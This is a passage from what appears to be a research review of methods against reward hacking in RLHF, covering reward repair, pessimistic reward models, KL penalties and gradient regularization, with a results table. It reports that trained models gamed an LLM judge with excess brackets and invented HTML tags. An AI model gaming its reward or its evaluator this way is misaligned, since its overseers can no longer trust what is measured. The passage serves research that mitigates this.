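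A weak reference makes this problem worse. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) tests a method for correcting the proxy reward in Laidlaw and colleagues' four non-RLHF environments. The method compares the proxy-trained policy's behavior with the reference's, collects preferences between the two, and learns a correction from them. The correction mainly lowers the reward for behavior that the proxy had overrated. The resulting policies outperformed the reference in every environment and did better than policies trained on the original proxy with the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties. Unlike a penalty, the method needs new feedback, and the preferences in these tests were simulated from the true reward.

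Another option is to train the reward model to score unfamiliar answers conservatively. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a KL penalty greatly improved policies trained on an ordinary reward model, but the policy trained on a pessimistic reward model did better without it.

### Recent tests on language models

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested KL penalties on rewards that are easy to exploit and rewards that are hard to exploit. They trained Qwen2.5 models with a learned reward model, with a small language model that judged mathematics answers, and with a fixed rule that checked the answers and their format. Their alternative to KL penalties, gradient regularization, penalizes the size of the reward's gradient, on the theory that exploits are often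 at narrow peaks, where small changes to the model sharply change the reward. The first three rows show win rates against reference answers, and the rest show true accuracy on grade-school mathematics.

| Reward and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 0.5B | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Reward model, 1.5B | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Reward model, 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
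| Language-model judge, 0.5B | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Language-model judge, 1.5B | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| Fixed rule, 0.5B | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Fixed rule, 1.5B | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

The KL penalty helped most where hacking was worst. Without it, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to 1.9% under the judge, and the researchers saw models exploit the judge with excess brackets and invented HTML tags. Under the fixed rule, the same kind of penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by eight points. Gradient regularization did better in every comparison without tying the model to the reference, although it could favor an exploit that lies on a broad plateau.

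A KL penalty does not always restrain reward hacking against an exploitable judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a judge that gave its verdict without reasoning first. A stronger judge's scores showed similar reward hacking at all the penalty weights tested, from 0.001 to 0.1.

None of these tests measures how reward hacking changes when only the direction of the KL penalty toward the reference model changes. Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF test changes only the divergence, but it compares KL with chi-squared. The comparison by He and colleagues changes the direction of the penalty toward the previous policy instead, and it does not test for reward hacking.

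Ackermann and colleagues also used a variant of GRPO, whose usual k3 loss has a forward-KL gradient, so their KL penalty may have restrained exploits much less than a true reverse-KL penalty would. Suppose the exploit is a single token with a probability of one in a billion under the reference model and 10% under the current model. Each time the current model samples the token, the k3 loss pushes against it with a weight of β, while a reverse-KL penalty in the reward pushes with a weight of 18.4β. If the reference probability were even lower, only the reverse-KL weight would grow.
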